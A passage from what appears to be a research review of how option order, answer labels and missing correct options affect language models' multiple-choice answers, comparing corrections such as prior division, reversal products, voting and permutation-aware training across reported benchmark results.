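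The two smallest models in that study scored 57% and 63%. At those levels, a large share of the answers could change without moving the score. An unchanged score is therefore good evidence of stability for GPT-5 but weak evidence for the small models.

### Eight orders against eight repeats

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used harder questions and a more thorough control in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*. They used 1,200 graduate-level questions and 500 from law exams, each with four to 32 options. Every model received each question with its options in eight orders and, as a control, eight times in the original order. Six of the models were current general-purpose language models running with little reasoning, including GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These six answered between 56% and 72% of the questions correctly.

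The order of the options affected the answers much more than the scores. When the researchers reversed it, GPT-6.1-Sol changed its answer on one in ten of the 1,700 questions. It lost 56 correct answers, gained 62 and switched from one wrong option to another on 52 questions, so its score rose by only six questions.

Many of these answer changes would have happened without reordering. Across the six language models, the share of questions that received more than one answer was only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points higher over the eight orders than over the eight identical requests. GLM-5.3-Flash, the least consistent of the six, gave the same answer to all eight identical requests on just 42% of the questions. Its answers already varied on most questions, so reordering had less room to add changes, and its small increase is weak evidence of how strongly order affects it.

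The study focused on Jev, a different kind of system made by the company TypeSafe. Jev assigns probabilities to a list of options supplied with each question and returns a choice, without writing an answer in words. Its form makes it the closest of these systems to a low-bandwidth oracle. Song and colleagues tested two versions of Jev and twelve models by other developers that reproduce its behaviour. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly at first but got wrong at least once in the full set of eight.

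| Model | Eight identical requests | Eight orders |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 9.2% | 27.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 8.8% | 27.8% |
| Twelve Jev reproductions | 0% to 1.3% | 23.2% to 64.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1% | 48.0% |

The reproductions almost never change an answer when the question stays exactly the same, yet the order of the options affects them far more than it affects the language models. Asking one of them the same question twice would therefore make it seem more reliable than it is. GLM often changes its answers whether or not the order changes. The comparison shows that choosing directly from a list doesn't prevent sensitivity to order. It doesn't show that this answer format causes the sensitivity, because the systems also differ in their training.

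Each option in this experiment kept its label when it moved. A constant bias toward one label would have favoured the same content in every order, so it can't explain the changes. That points to position, although the researchers leave the mechanism open. One of the reproductions, pplx-decider-v1.1-27b, partially tests the causal attention proposal because some of its layers can read in both directions, while the others process text in the usual way. It lost 30.0% of its initially correct answers under reordering, less than most of the other reproductions but slightly more than Jev, so letting part of a model read in both directions was evidently not enough to solve the problem.

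### Do order effects return when a model is unsure?

If the answers that change are those to close questions, a model that looks steady on an exam should be less steady on harder material, and Jev is. On the graduate-level questions, reordering the options changed its answers to 28% to 31% of those rated easy and 61% to 63% of those rated hard. Of the hard questions it first answered correctly, it got more than half wrong in at least one other order. The difference between easy and hard questions remained when Song and colleagues compared only questions with ten options, so longer lists do not explain it.

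The language models give weaker support. Their answers became less stable on hard questions, but by less than Jev's, except for those of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which became slightly more stable. All six models were steadier on the 487 questions that they and both versions of Jev had first answered correctly. GPT-6.1-Sol stayed right in every order on 98.4% of these, compared with 88.9% of all the questions it had first got right. For GLM, the figures were 69.6% and 52.0%. These percentages are good evidence that answers become less stable on harder questions. They don't show how much of the additional instability comes from order, because they count every change across the eight orders, including those that a simple repeat would have produced.

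Questions without a correct answer allow a cleaner comparison. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend courses of action in 151 invented scenarios. Each model received every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time. In the escalation scenarios, which had five options, each position in the list received between 16.5% and 22.7% of the answers. An even split would be 20%.

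These shares show only that the answers were not concentrated in one position. All five runs agreed on just 43% of the escalation prompts, but the order changed every time, so the disagreement could come from the order, randomness in the replies, or both.

Two of the other topics had only two options each, which makes them easier to compare. When asked whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, the models nearly always recommended against it, and no model chose either list position more than 50.2% of the time. The models were much more divided on whether a state should cooperate with an arms control agreement. Seven of the eight chose the second option more often than the first on that topic, and Llama 4 Maverick chose the second option 65.3% of the time.

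Jensen and colleagues do not consider these imbalances a major concern. For Llama, that seems too relaxed. Suppose that it chooses "cooperate" with probability s when that option comes second and f when it comes first. With the order decided at random, the second place receives

½ × s + ½ × (1 − f) = ½ + (s − f) / 2

of the answers. A share of 65.3% means that s − f averages about 0.31. Moving an option from first place to second made Llama about 31 percentage points more likely to recommend it. Random variation between runs can't produce this, because it has no reason to favour the second place. On the question of pursuing nuclear weapons, the same calculation gives less than half a point for every model.

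The comparison suggests that order matters most when the model has no firm preference. Order may still bias a model that has a firm preference, but the preference can hide the bias, as it did in Huang's dilemmas.

Whether an oracle would have this problem depends on how unsure the oracle is, not on how unsure the people consulting it are. It might have a clear answer to a scientific question that no person can settle, so the order of the options would make little difference. GPT-6.1-Sol shows how far a strong model can get on exam questions with known answers. Greater ability is less reassuring on questions like the one about arms control, where the considerations may remain finely balanced however much the model knows.

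## Which corrections work, and what does each leave behind?

A slight preference for a letter or a position can decide an answer when a model rates two options almost equally. The two main ways to deal with this without changing the model are prior correction and order averaging. Prior correction estimates how much the model favours each label and divides that preference out of its probabilities. Order averaging asks the model the same question with the options in several orders and combines its answers according to the content of the options. Some developers have instead changed how they train or build the model.

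Asking a model to be unbiased does little to reduce option bias. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, but the standard deviation of its MMLU accuracy across the four answer letters rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it modestly, to 4.5. The researchers also advise against removing the letters, since this usually made the models less accurate.

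### Dividing out a preference for a label

Suppose a model gives the letters A to D the probabilities in the second column below. Earlier tests suggest that it favours the letters in the proportions in the third column, regardless of which answers they label.

| Letter | Model's probability | Prior | Probability ÷ prior | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
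| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The correction changes the answer from A to B because the model gave A the highest probability, but only as much as its general preference for A would predict, while it gave B more than usual. The calculation requires an estimate of the model's general preference for each option, called the prior, but not the correct answer. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the prior.

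Contextual calibration, which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), estimates a model's prior for each label by replacing the question with something meaningless, such as "N/A". The experimenter keeps the instructions and worked examples, records the probability of each label, and uses those probabilities as the prior for every real question. Jeong and colleagues credit the method with an average gain of about five percentage points for GPT-3.

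Their own method, SCOPE, also uses empty prompts, but it moves the correct option toward letters that the model rarely picks and leaves the model's answers unchanged. This works only when the tester knows the correct answer, as in an exam, and it can overcorrect. If the chance of placing the correct answer at a letter is inversely proportional to the model's preference for that letter, a model that blindly followed the prior in the table above would score 22%. It would score 25%, like any other blind guesser, if correct answers were placed at random.

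All of these methods assume that a model's preference on an empty prompt is also its preference on a real question. Bhatt and Ivanova tested an extreme version of this assumption on their yes/no questions. They measured the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" right after the start-of-text marker, with no prompt, and subtracted them from the log probabilities for each question.

They compared this with an estimate from real questions. Let the averages below run over a set of questions of the same kind:

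c = ½ × (average log p(yes) − average log p(no)).

For each new question, the correction subtracts c from log p(yes) and adds it to log p(no). (The paper's text reverses the signs, presumably by mistake, since that would double the bias.) Suppose the two averages are −0.5 and −1.3, so c is half their difference, 0.4. If the model then gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.35, the odds for "yes" are 1.57. The correction divides these odds by e^0.8, or about 2.23, which lowers them to 0.71 and changes the answer to "no".

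The next table shows how the two corrections changed the average lean and average accuracy, relative to their original values. A change of −100% in the lean means it disappeared, and a decrease of more than 100% means it reversed.

| Questions and prompt | Lean, no-prompt estimate | Accuracy | Lean, real-question estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, question only | −151% | −13% | −102% | +1% |
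| With context, question only | −136% | −6% | −91% | +2% |
| General knowledge, worked examples | −56% | +2% | −93% | +7% |
| With context, worked examples | −208% | −1% | −106% | +5% |

The estimate from real questions is clearly better. In the last row, correcting with the no-prompt estimate reversed the lean and made it slightly stronger. This doesn't refute contextual calibration, which keeps the rest of the prompt. But Ok and colleagues also cite evidence that estimates from prompts without content can make results worse.

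The better method treats any average preference for "yes" as a bias, which is right only if "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. Bhatt and Ivanova could guarantee this balance because they built the datasets. In Braun's German contracts, very few clauses were void, so the correction would count a well-informed model's frequent "no" as a bias and push it toward "yes".

Batch calibration, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, works with any set of labels. It divides each label's probability by that label's average probability over a batch of questions. When each multiple-choice question is shown in only one order, the average for C will be high if C is often correct, so the correction can wrongly lower the scores of correct answers. Ok and colleagues avoided this by averaging over every rotation of the options.

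### Estimating the prior from a few questions

Zheng and colleagues' own method, PriDe, uses rotations too, but only for a small part of the questions. It works as follows.

1. Take a sample of the questions, for example 5%, and ask each one in every rotation.
2. For each letter, average the logarithms of its probabilities over the rotations, then turn these averages back into probabilities that add up to 1. This gives the prior for that question.
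3. Average the priors over the sample.
4. Ask every other question once, in its usual order, and divide the letter probabilities by the average prior.

For 1,000 questions with four options, rotating the options on only 50 takes 50 × 4 + 950 = 1,150 requests, compared with 4,000 for rotating them on every question. The estimate was about the same whether the sample was 2% or 20% of the questions. A prior estimated on one subject also worked reasonably well on another, but accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different, so Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating the prior again when the questions change.

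PriDe doesn't need to separate label bias from position bias. The letters always run in order from A at the top, so the prior for A includes any bias toward the first position. For the same reason, the prior would be wrong for a list with the letters in a different order.

PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and it usually replaced them with the model's second choice.

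The method assumes that the model's underlying preference for each option is the same in every order, and that a single average prior suits all the questions. If the first assumption held and the correction used each question's exact prior, the model would choose the same content in every order, except in ties. Ok and colleagues' results show how far real models are from this consistency.

### Combining several orders

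Order averaging works without an estimate of the model's preference for particular letters. If each option appears equally often at every letter, a fixed preference for A helps them all by the same amount. Rotating the options achieves this with the fewest requests, K for K options. Using every possible order takes K! requests, which is 24 for four options, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten.

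An experimenter can combine the results from different option orders by averaging each option's probabilities or by counting which option the model chose most often. *Unveiling Selection Biases* used a method that takes only two requests. It asks the question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities for each option.

| Option | First order | Reversed order | Product |
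|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.40 (at A) | 0.15 (at D) | 0.060 |
| X | 0.30 (at B) | 0.30 (at C) | 0.090 |
| Y | 0.20 (at C) | 0.20 (at B) | 0.040 |
| Z | 0.10 (at D) | 0.35 (at A) | 0.035 |

The model answers A both times, which means W in the first order and Z in the second. X has the highest product because it is a close second in both orders. A vote would have counted one answer for W, one for Z and none for X.

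Listing the options W, X, Y and Z in that order and then in reverse does not put every option at every letter. W and Z appear only at A and D, and X and Y only at B and C. If the model adds a fixed bonus to each letter's log probability, the reversal cancels this preference only if the bonuses for A and D have the same sum as the bonuses for B and C.

| Preference | A | B | C | D | A + D | B + C |
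|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from A to D | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating letters | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outer letters over inner | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| A alone | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

Reversing the options completely removes a drift from A to D, but it leaves all of a preference for the outer letters and part of a preference for A alone. Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences of these shapes to real models' scores on MMLU questions. Adding a drift or an alternating preference changed none of the answers from the product, while a preference for the outer letters remained almost in full. PriDe, with a fresh estimate of the prior, largely removed all of them. About half of the unevenness in the models' own preferences on four-option tests was of the kind that survives a reversal.

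Rotating four options, W, X, Y and Z, through every position cancels any fixed preference for a letter, but it doesn't remove every effect of order. The options stay in the same circular sequence, so W comes immediately before X in three of the four rotations. If reading W before X makes X look better, rotating the list won't balance this out.

Khan and colleagues measured the order bias that remains after averaging over rotations, using two small Qwen3 models at full precision. They averaged the probabilities over the four rotations of a list, did the same for the reversed list, and compared the answers.

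| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one order | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| Accuracy, average of four orders | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| Answers that differ between two single orders | 41.6% | 27.7% |
| Answers that differ between the two averages | 19.3% | 15.3% |

Averaging roughly halved the disagreement and made both models more accurate. But for the larger model, the answer to about one question in six or seven still depended on whether the person had written the list forwards or backwards. Ok and colleagues found something similar without averaging. Of the questions whose answers stayed the same in all four rotations, about 10% had answers that changed in another, equally balanced set of four orders.

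Only using all K! orders of the K options makes the questioner's original order irrelevant, because the set of prompts is then the same whichever order the questioner started with. Even then, the answer stays the same only if the model responds to identical prompts in the same way.

### Where the answers land and how often they change

Ok and colleagues compared both kinds of correction on the same models and questions, using the benchmarks with at least three options. In the next table, the placement range is how far accuracy moves when all the correct answers are placed at one letter and then another. A question flips if its answer changes between rotations, and the table gives the share of questions that stopped or started flipping. A consistently wrong answer is the same wrong option in every rotation. The last two columns give changes in percentage points.

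| Correction | Placement range | Stopped flipping | Started flipping | Accuracy | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | | | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 3.5% | 2.7% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | 8.2 | 2.6% | 1.3% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 15.9% | 0.9% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 16.7% | 1.0% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch calibration, then reversal product | 4.6 | 16.9% | 0.9% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

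PriDe and the reversal product narrow the placement range by similar amounts but affect the answers differently. PriDe made some answers stable and nearly as many others unstable, so the flip rate hardly changed. The unstable answers did fall less often on the letter that the model's prior favoured most, which received 34.9% of the answers to the flipping questions before the correction and 22.8% afterwards.

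PriDe helps a tester who wants a model's average score to depend less on the answer key. It does little for someone who asks one question once and wants to know whether another order would have produced another answer. With PriDe, the order of the options still changed which of two models scored higher in 15.4% of pairs, the same as with no correction. The reversal product lowered this to 10.6%.

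The standard deviation of accuracy across the answer letters fell from 0.064 to 0.036 with either method. Many studies report only a single bias score like this one, so they would have missed the difference between the two methods. Ok and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which PriDe lowered this score but raised two other measures of bias.

Using both kinds of correction gave the narrowest range. The prior correction removes preferences that remain after the reversal, such as a preference for the outer letters, and the reversal makes the answers steadier. But adding PriDe to the product did not make the answers much steadier than the product alone. Applying two prior corrections in a row was little better than applying one.

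### Consistent but wrong

The main drawback of the reversal product, shown in the last column of the table, is that it sometimes settles on a wrong answer. Out of every 100 questions, about 16 stopped flipping. Roughly ten of these settled on the correct answer and six on a wrong one.

The accuracy gain is smaller than one might expect from those numbers because the model often already answered the flipping questions correctly in some rotations. If a model gets a question right in two of four rotations, settling on the correct answer gains half a point for that question, and settling on a wrong answer loses half a point. About two in five of the new consistently wrong answers didn't lower accuracy, because the model had already been wrong in every rotation and had only moved between wrong options.

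Combining orders usually produced the answer the model already gave most often. This was true for 90% of the questions that became consistently wrong, counting the model's choices over all the rotations and their reverses. Averaging can remove the effect of option order without correcting the model's underlying mistake.

When a correction makes a model's answers consistent across option orders, someone who doesn't know the correct answer loses information. Before the correction, asking again in another order might have revealed that the model was unsure. Afterwards, the same wrong answer comes back each time. A majority vote over a fixed set of orders is the extreme case, because it returns one answer whatever order the questioner started with. Its flip rate is zero by construction, even for a model that is no more accurate than chance, so that zero is not evidence of reliability.

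The individual answers are worth keeping because the winning answer alone doesn't show how closely they agreed. A vote of four to none is a stronger reason to act on the result than a vote of two to one to one.

### The cost in requests, and models that hide their probabilities

The number of requests for 1,000 questions with four options depends heavily on the method.

| Method | Requests | Needs label probabilities |
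|---|---|---|
| One order, no correction | 1,000 | No |
| PriDe with a 5% sample | 1,150 | Yes |
| Reversal product | 2,000 | Yes |
| Vote over four rotations | 4,000 | No |
| Vote over all 24 orders | 24,000 | No |

The actual amount of computation can be lower, because a program can process the part of the prompt before the options once and reuse the result. Another way to save on a person's own computer is to store the model's weights in fewer bits. Khan and colleagues found that using 6 bits instead of 16 lost no accuracy in their two models and cut the data read for each answer to 39%. Two orders at 6 bits therefore read less data than one at 16. They recommend using the savings to run up to four orders. Extra orders rarely made up for the accuracy lost by cutting the weights to 4 or 3 bits.

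Long lists of options require much more computation. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) describes a system called AnyJev, which divides out a prior and averages over all rotations of the options. On two tasks with 20 options, this reduced its flip rate from 0.33 to 0.14 on one and 0.18 on the other, but each question needed 20 passes through the model.

The companies that host closed models often return only text, but the probability of each option can still be estimated by sampling. Zheng and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5-Turbo by collecting 100 replies to each prompt and counting the letters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, is therefore slightly too strong in concluding that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when a model returns only text. Sampling takes 400 replies to rotate a single four-option question, and the estimates are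 rough. If a letter's true probability is 0.10, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.03. A letter that never appears gets an estimate of zero, for which PriDe's logarithm is undefined.

Voting across option orders needs only the chosen letters. *PageRecall* (2026), a study of a system that answers questions from scientific papers, describes a vote over three orders: the original, its reverse and a rotation. The vote changed four of the system's answers to 50 test questions and raised its score from 42 to 46, so all four changes were corrections. If each change were as likely to spoil an answer as to fix one, all four would be corrections one time in 16, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence. The system chose D 22 times before the vote and still chose it 20 times afterward.

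### Training a model to ignore the order

A correction in training would require no extra computation when people use the model. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) adapts a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers a question several times and training reinforces the answers that earn more reward than the group's average. In the adapted version, the group includes answers to the same question with its options in different orders. The training program translates each letter back into the option it stood for, and the total reward includes a bonus for answers that match the group's most frequent choice.

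Unlike PriDe, the bonus targets flips directly, but it carries the same risk as a vote. If a model chooses a wrong option in three orders out of four and the correct one in the fourth, the bonus rewards the three wrong answers. Training could then make the model consistently wrong, unless the rest of the reward favours correct answers strongly enough.

*Rigel-Ladon* tests a simpler kind of training on Laya, a small open model that, like Jev, gives a probability for each option on a list without writing any text. With 12 options in 24 random orders, the original model changed its answer on 31% of the questions. A version trained further with shuffled options changed its answer on 11%. That version also learned from 2,818 new examples, so the shuffling may not account for the whole drop.

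A third version processed the options in parallel instead of as a sequence, and its answers never changed when the options were reordered. This is the only approach here that removes order effects in a single request. Scoring each option separately also removes them, but the model then can't compare the options. Jiao, Huang and Zhang use a related design in *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, in which reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. They want to exploit order effects instead of removing them, because some orders improve a model's answers.

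Making a model's answers stable across option orders can bring little gain in accuracy, as it did for Laya. A vote over the 24 orders raised the original model's accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered the further-trained model's by 0.1. On other sets of questions, averaging over ten orders gained at most 2.2 points, and none of the gains was clearly different from zero. These results come from one family of small models and from texts that another language model wrote, so they may not carry over to larger systems.

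Another correction is to edit the trained model. In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang (2025) identified the internal components that contribute to a preference for certain option symbols and adjusted their activity, with stronger adjustments for components that have a larger effect. This reduced the preference and improved the answers. Like the other changes to a model's insides, it requires access to the model's weights.

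### Yes/no questions need a reversed question too

Averaging over option orders cancels only preferences for a position. A preference for the word "no" remains, because the word is the same in either position. Huang's balanced letters remove that preference too. They don't remove verdict attachment, the preference for the affirmative verdict itself, because affirming "Do you approve X?" supports X in every version.

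When GPT-5.6-Luna answered with letters, its 57% for "approve" suggests that it slightly favoured the cost-benefit course, but its 85% for "oppose" suggests that it favoured that course only 15% of the time. Someone who had balanced everything else but asked only the "approve" question would have got the direction of the model's preference wrong.

Asking both questions and combining the answers by content gives (57 + 15) / 2 = 36%. This cancels the pull toward affirming if the pull is equally strong in both questions. It may not be, since the size of Luna's verdict attachment depended on how Huang reversed the question. The answers to a single dilemma can also tie. If the model affirms both questions, its answers support opposite courses of action, which is evidence of bias but gives the questioner no usable answer.

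The correction also has to match the answer labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned toward "no" when the labels were words but toward B when they were letters, so a prior estimated from one set of labels would be useless or harmful for the other.

Reversed questions could also fix the weak point in Bhatt and Ivanova's method. A consistent model favours "yes" on one question of each pair exactly as much as it favours "no" on the other, so its average preference over the pairs should be zero, whatever the correct answers are. If the average isn't zero, the model leans towards one answer, and an experimenter could subtract that lean without knowing how many correct answers are "yes". The method would work best for factual questions with exact opposites, and less well for "approve" and "oppose", which leave room for neutrality.

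## What happens when none of the permitted answers is right?

All of these corrections assume that the list contains a right answer. Suppose a plant manager asks a system, "Has the leak in reactor 2 been repaired? Yes or no", and reactor 2 never had a leak. Either answer will leave the manager believing there was a leak, because the question assumes one. If the system answers "yes", the manager will believe that someone fixed the leak. If it answers "no", the manager will believe that the reactor is still leaking and may shut it down. "No" is arguably true, since nobody has repaired a leak there, but almost anyone would misunderstand it.

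Anyone who writes a restricted question assumes that it makes sense and that exactly one of the options is correct. The methods in the previous sections don't check these assumptions. Order averaging can't help when every option is wrong, because reordering the options can only change which wrong answer the model picks.

Reversing the question can even be misleading. A well-informed respondent might answer "no" both to "Has the leak been repaired?" and to "Is the leak still unrepaired?", because there is no leak. Huang's measure would count this as a bias toward the word "no". It would find no bias in a respondent that answered "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, though both answers would mislead the manager.

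### Choosing among wrong answers

*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) gave models simple sums with two wrong answers, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4, and told them to reply only with A or B. A model succeeded if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer. The researchers averaged the results over both orders of the options, so a preference for A or B can't explain the failures.

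GPT-4o never succeeded under this instruction, although it got every sum right when one of the two options was correct. A warning that the answer might not be among the options raised its success rate to 0.9%. The same warning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.1% to 99%. Later training had no consistent effect. Qwen2-Math-7B fell from 99% as a base model to 16% after training on human preferences, while DeepSeekMath-7B went from 92% to 100%.

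This test partly measures how closely models follow instructions, because a model that replied "A" may have detected that both options were wrong. Every successful reply also broke the required format, so no model could have succeeded if software had discarded everything except a choice of A or B, as a low-bandwidth oracle requires.

Góral and colleagues gave 50 people a similar test with three trick questions among 30. They conclude that over 80% struggled with the trick questions, but this is inconsistent with their own figures. Fourteen people spotted none of the three and the average was 2.02, so at least 29 people must have spotted all three.

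Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and let newer models reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt included the scoring rule, under which a correct choice earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining scored 0, and an instruction to abstain if no option was valid. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model had answered correctly every time with the full list of options.

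| Model | Correct, full list | Chose a wrong option after the deletion | Same, questions it reliably got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last two columns are close for the stronger models, so their errors mostly don't come from failing to solve the original question. Models may also do better on mathematics than on other subjects, because they can work out the answer and see that it isn't among the options. On 340 questions from a wider range of subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time.

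The size of the penalty made almost no difference. GPT-5-mini's error rate on the questions it reliably got right was 13.1% with the smallest penalty and 13.2% with the largest. A model that took the scoring into account should have abstained more as the penalty rose, unless it was nearly certain of its choices. If a model assigns an option a probability p of being correct and a wrong choice loses x points, choosing that option has an expected score of 4p − x(1 − p). This is positive when p is greater than x / (4 + x), which is 11% for a penalty of half a point and 33% for a penalty of two points.

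The wording of the instruction mattered much more. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 32.5% of its reliable questions when the instruction was about abstaining if unsure, but on only 9.1% when it mentioned that there might be no valid option. This is a reason not to treat "I don't know" and "none of these" as interchangeable. A respondent can be sure that every option is wrong, in which case "I don't know" is also wrong. In the reactor example, that answer would leave the manager believing that there is a leak and that nobody knows its condition.

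These errors may occur because models rank the options against one another without checking whether the best one is good enough. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes this explanation after finding that models that answered a question consistently could still fail when only its wrong options remained. A consistent answer may therefore be only the option that the model ranks as least wrong.

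### Adding "none of the above"

The obvious remedy is to add an option for rejecting the others. Adding one to a yes/no question slightly increases the information an answer can carry, from 1 bit to about 1.58 bits, but models have to use the option correctly.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU questions after replacing the correct answer with "None of the above". The models often failed to choose it, and accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 90.1% to 60.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the phrase replaced a wrong option instead, scores stayed close to the originals, which means the models rarely chose it wrongly.

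Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the questions. In one, the model must choose the name for an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. With the correct answer, "a fetus", removed, the next best option is "an embryo", the stage just before, and a reasonable person might accept it. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such questions but relied mainly on GPT-4o to find them, and its judgments matched people's on only 72.4% of a sample.

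Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured both kinds of error on newer models. They removed the correct answer from 40% of their questions, which were about long passages. In one format the instruction allowed the reply "none", and in another "none of these" was an option. The models answered with little or no reasoning.

| Model | No right answer, "none" only in the instruction: chose an option anyway | No right answer, "none" in the list: chose another option | Right answer present, "none" in the list: chose "none" |
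|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.0% | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17.3% | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.7% | 33.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7% | 52.2% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 45.7% | 18.9% |

Including a "none" option helped all eleven models in the study reject lists with no right answer, and it more than halved Qwen3-8B's error rate. But the models also chose "none" on many questions where the right answer was listed. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 95.5% of such questions correctly in the ordinary format, so most of its mistaken "none" answers probably replaced correct ones.

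The chance that a "none" answer is right therefore depends on how common lists with no right answer are. In the experiment, 40% of the lists had no right answer, and at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates about 77% of its "none" answers would be justified. If the same rates held when only 10% of lists had no right answer, 36% would be justified. At 1%, only about 5% would be, so someone who writes lists carefully would find that most "none" answers were wrong.

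Training can shift the balance between the two errors. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with "None of the above" as an option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was correct and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Overall accuracy therefore rises substantially if the two cases are equally common, but falls if the option is rarely correct.

The extra option also has its own wording, label and position, so the same biases can affect it. GPT-4o-mini got 47.6% of Tam and colleagues' questions right when the correct option read "None of the above" and 37.6% when it read "Answer not found". Test writers usually put such an option last, where a model with a bias against the last position or the letter D will tend to choose it less often. They can rotate it with the others, but "none of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list, so "none of these"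 works better.

### Systems that can only choose

Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested Jev and two competitors, Liquid d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. All three pick from a list without writing any text, and the probabilities each system gives to the choices add up to 1.

For some questions, the systems received the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case and had to pick which of ten articles of the human rights convention the state had violated. In 153 cases, the correct answer was none of them. When the systems had no option to say so, they gave their top choice an average probability of 0.83 to 0.87. When Munot added "none of the above", Jev chose it in 37% of these cases, Luna Decisions in 17% and Liquid d1 in 7%.

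When the choices were unrelated to the question, such as random passages, the three systems chose "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time, so they can evidently use the option when the whole list is clearly irrelevant. The court cases are harder to interpret, because even a system that readily rejects lists would name an article if it misjudged the law.

Luna Decisions can also refuse to answer, without giving a reason. It refused about 46% of the lists of random choices, counting those with and without a "none" option together. When Munot added a "none" option to one refused request and resent it, the system answered. A refusal is useful to the questioner, but it is effectively another permitted answer that isn't on the list.

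A list can also contain more than one right answer. In one example, the three systems were asked whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin was older and told to choose every passage that supported the answer. Two passages were needed, one with each player's date of birth. All three systems gave Rubin's passage a probability of at least 0.93 and Sharapova's at most 0.07, although they could have given each 0.5. Across all the lists with several right answers, the most and least probable right answers differed by an average of 55 to 74 percentage points. A reader who took a low probability to mean "wrong" would often reject a correct choice.

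Munot also gave the models lists of five copies of a correct choice, identical except for their position and a random name. Liquid d1 and Luna Decisions chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers. Jev had a weaker preference, which was sometimes for the last copy. Position matters most when options are closely matched, and this is an extreme case because the list's author made them equally good.

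### When the question itself is wrong

A "None of these" option might have helped with the reactor question, but the manager would have needed to know that something could be wrong with the question. In most research on false assumptions, models answer in their own words, which should make it easier for them to object.

Reasoning models often fail to challenge false claims that a request takes for granted. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into requests that took the claim for granted to different degrees, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Another language model judged the responses. Reasoning models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37% to 70% when the requests were most insistent.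 Some of the other claims were partly true, so neither "yes" nor "no" was right. Gemini 2.5 Flash took a neutral position on 18.5% of these without reasoning and 5.0% with it.

Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model with a comparable figure, rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own test results.

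Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on the problem. In Sathyanathan and colleagues' test, it raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite when it tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some with false premises and others with missing information or no known answer. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer, though this figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones.

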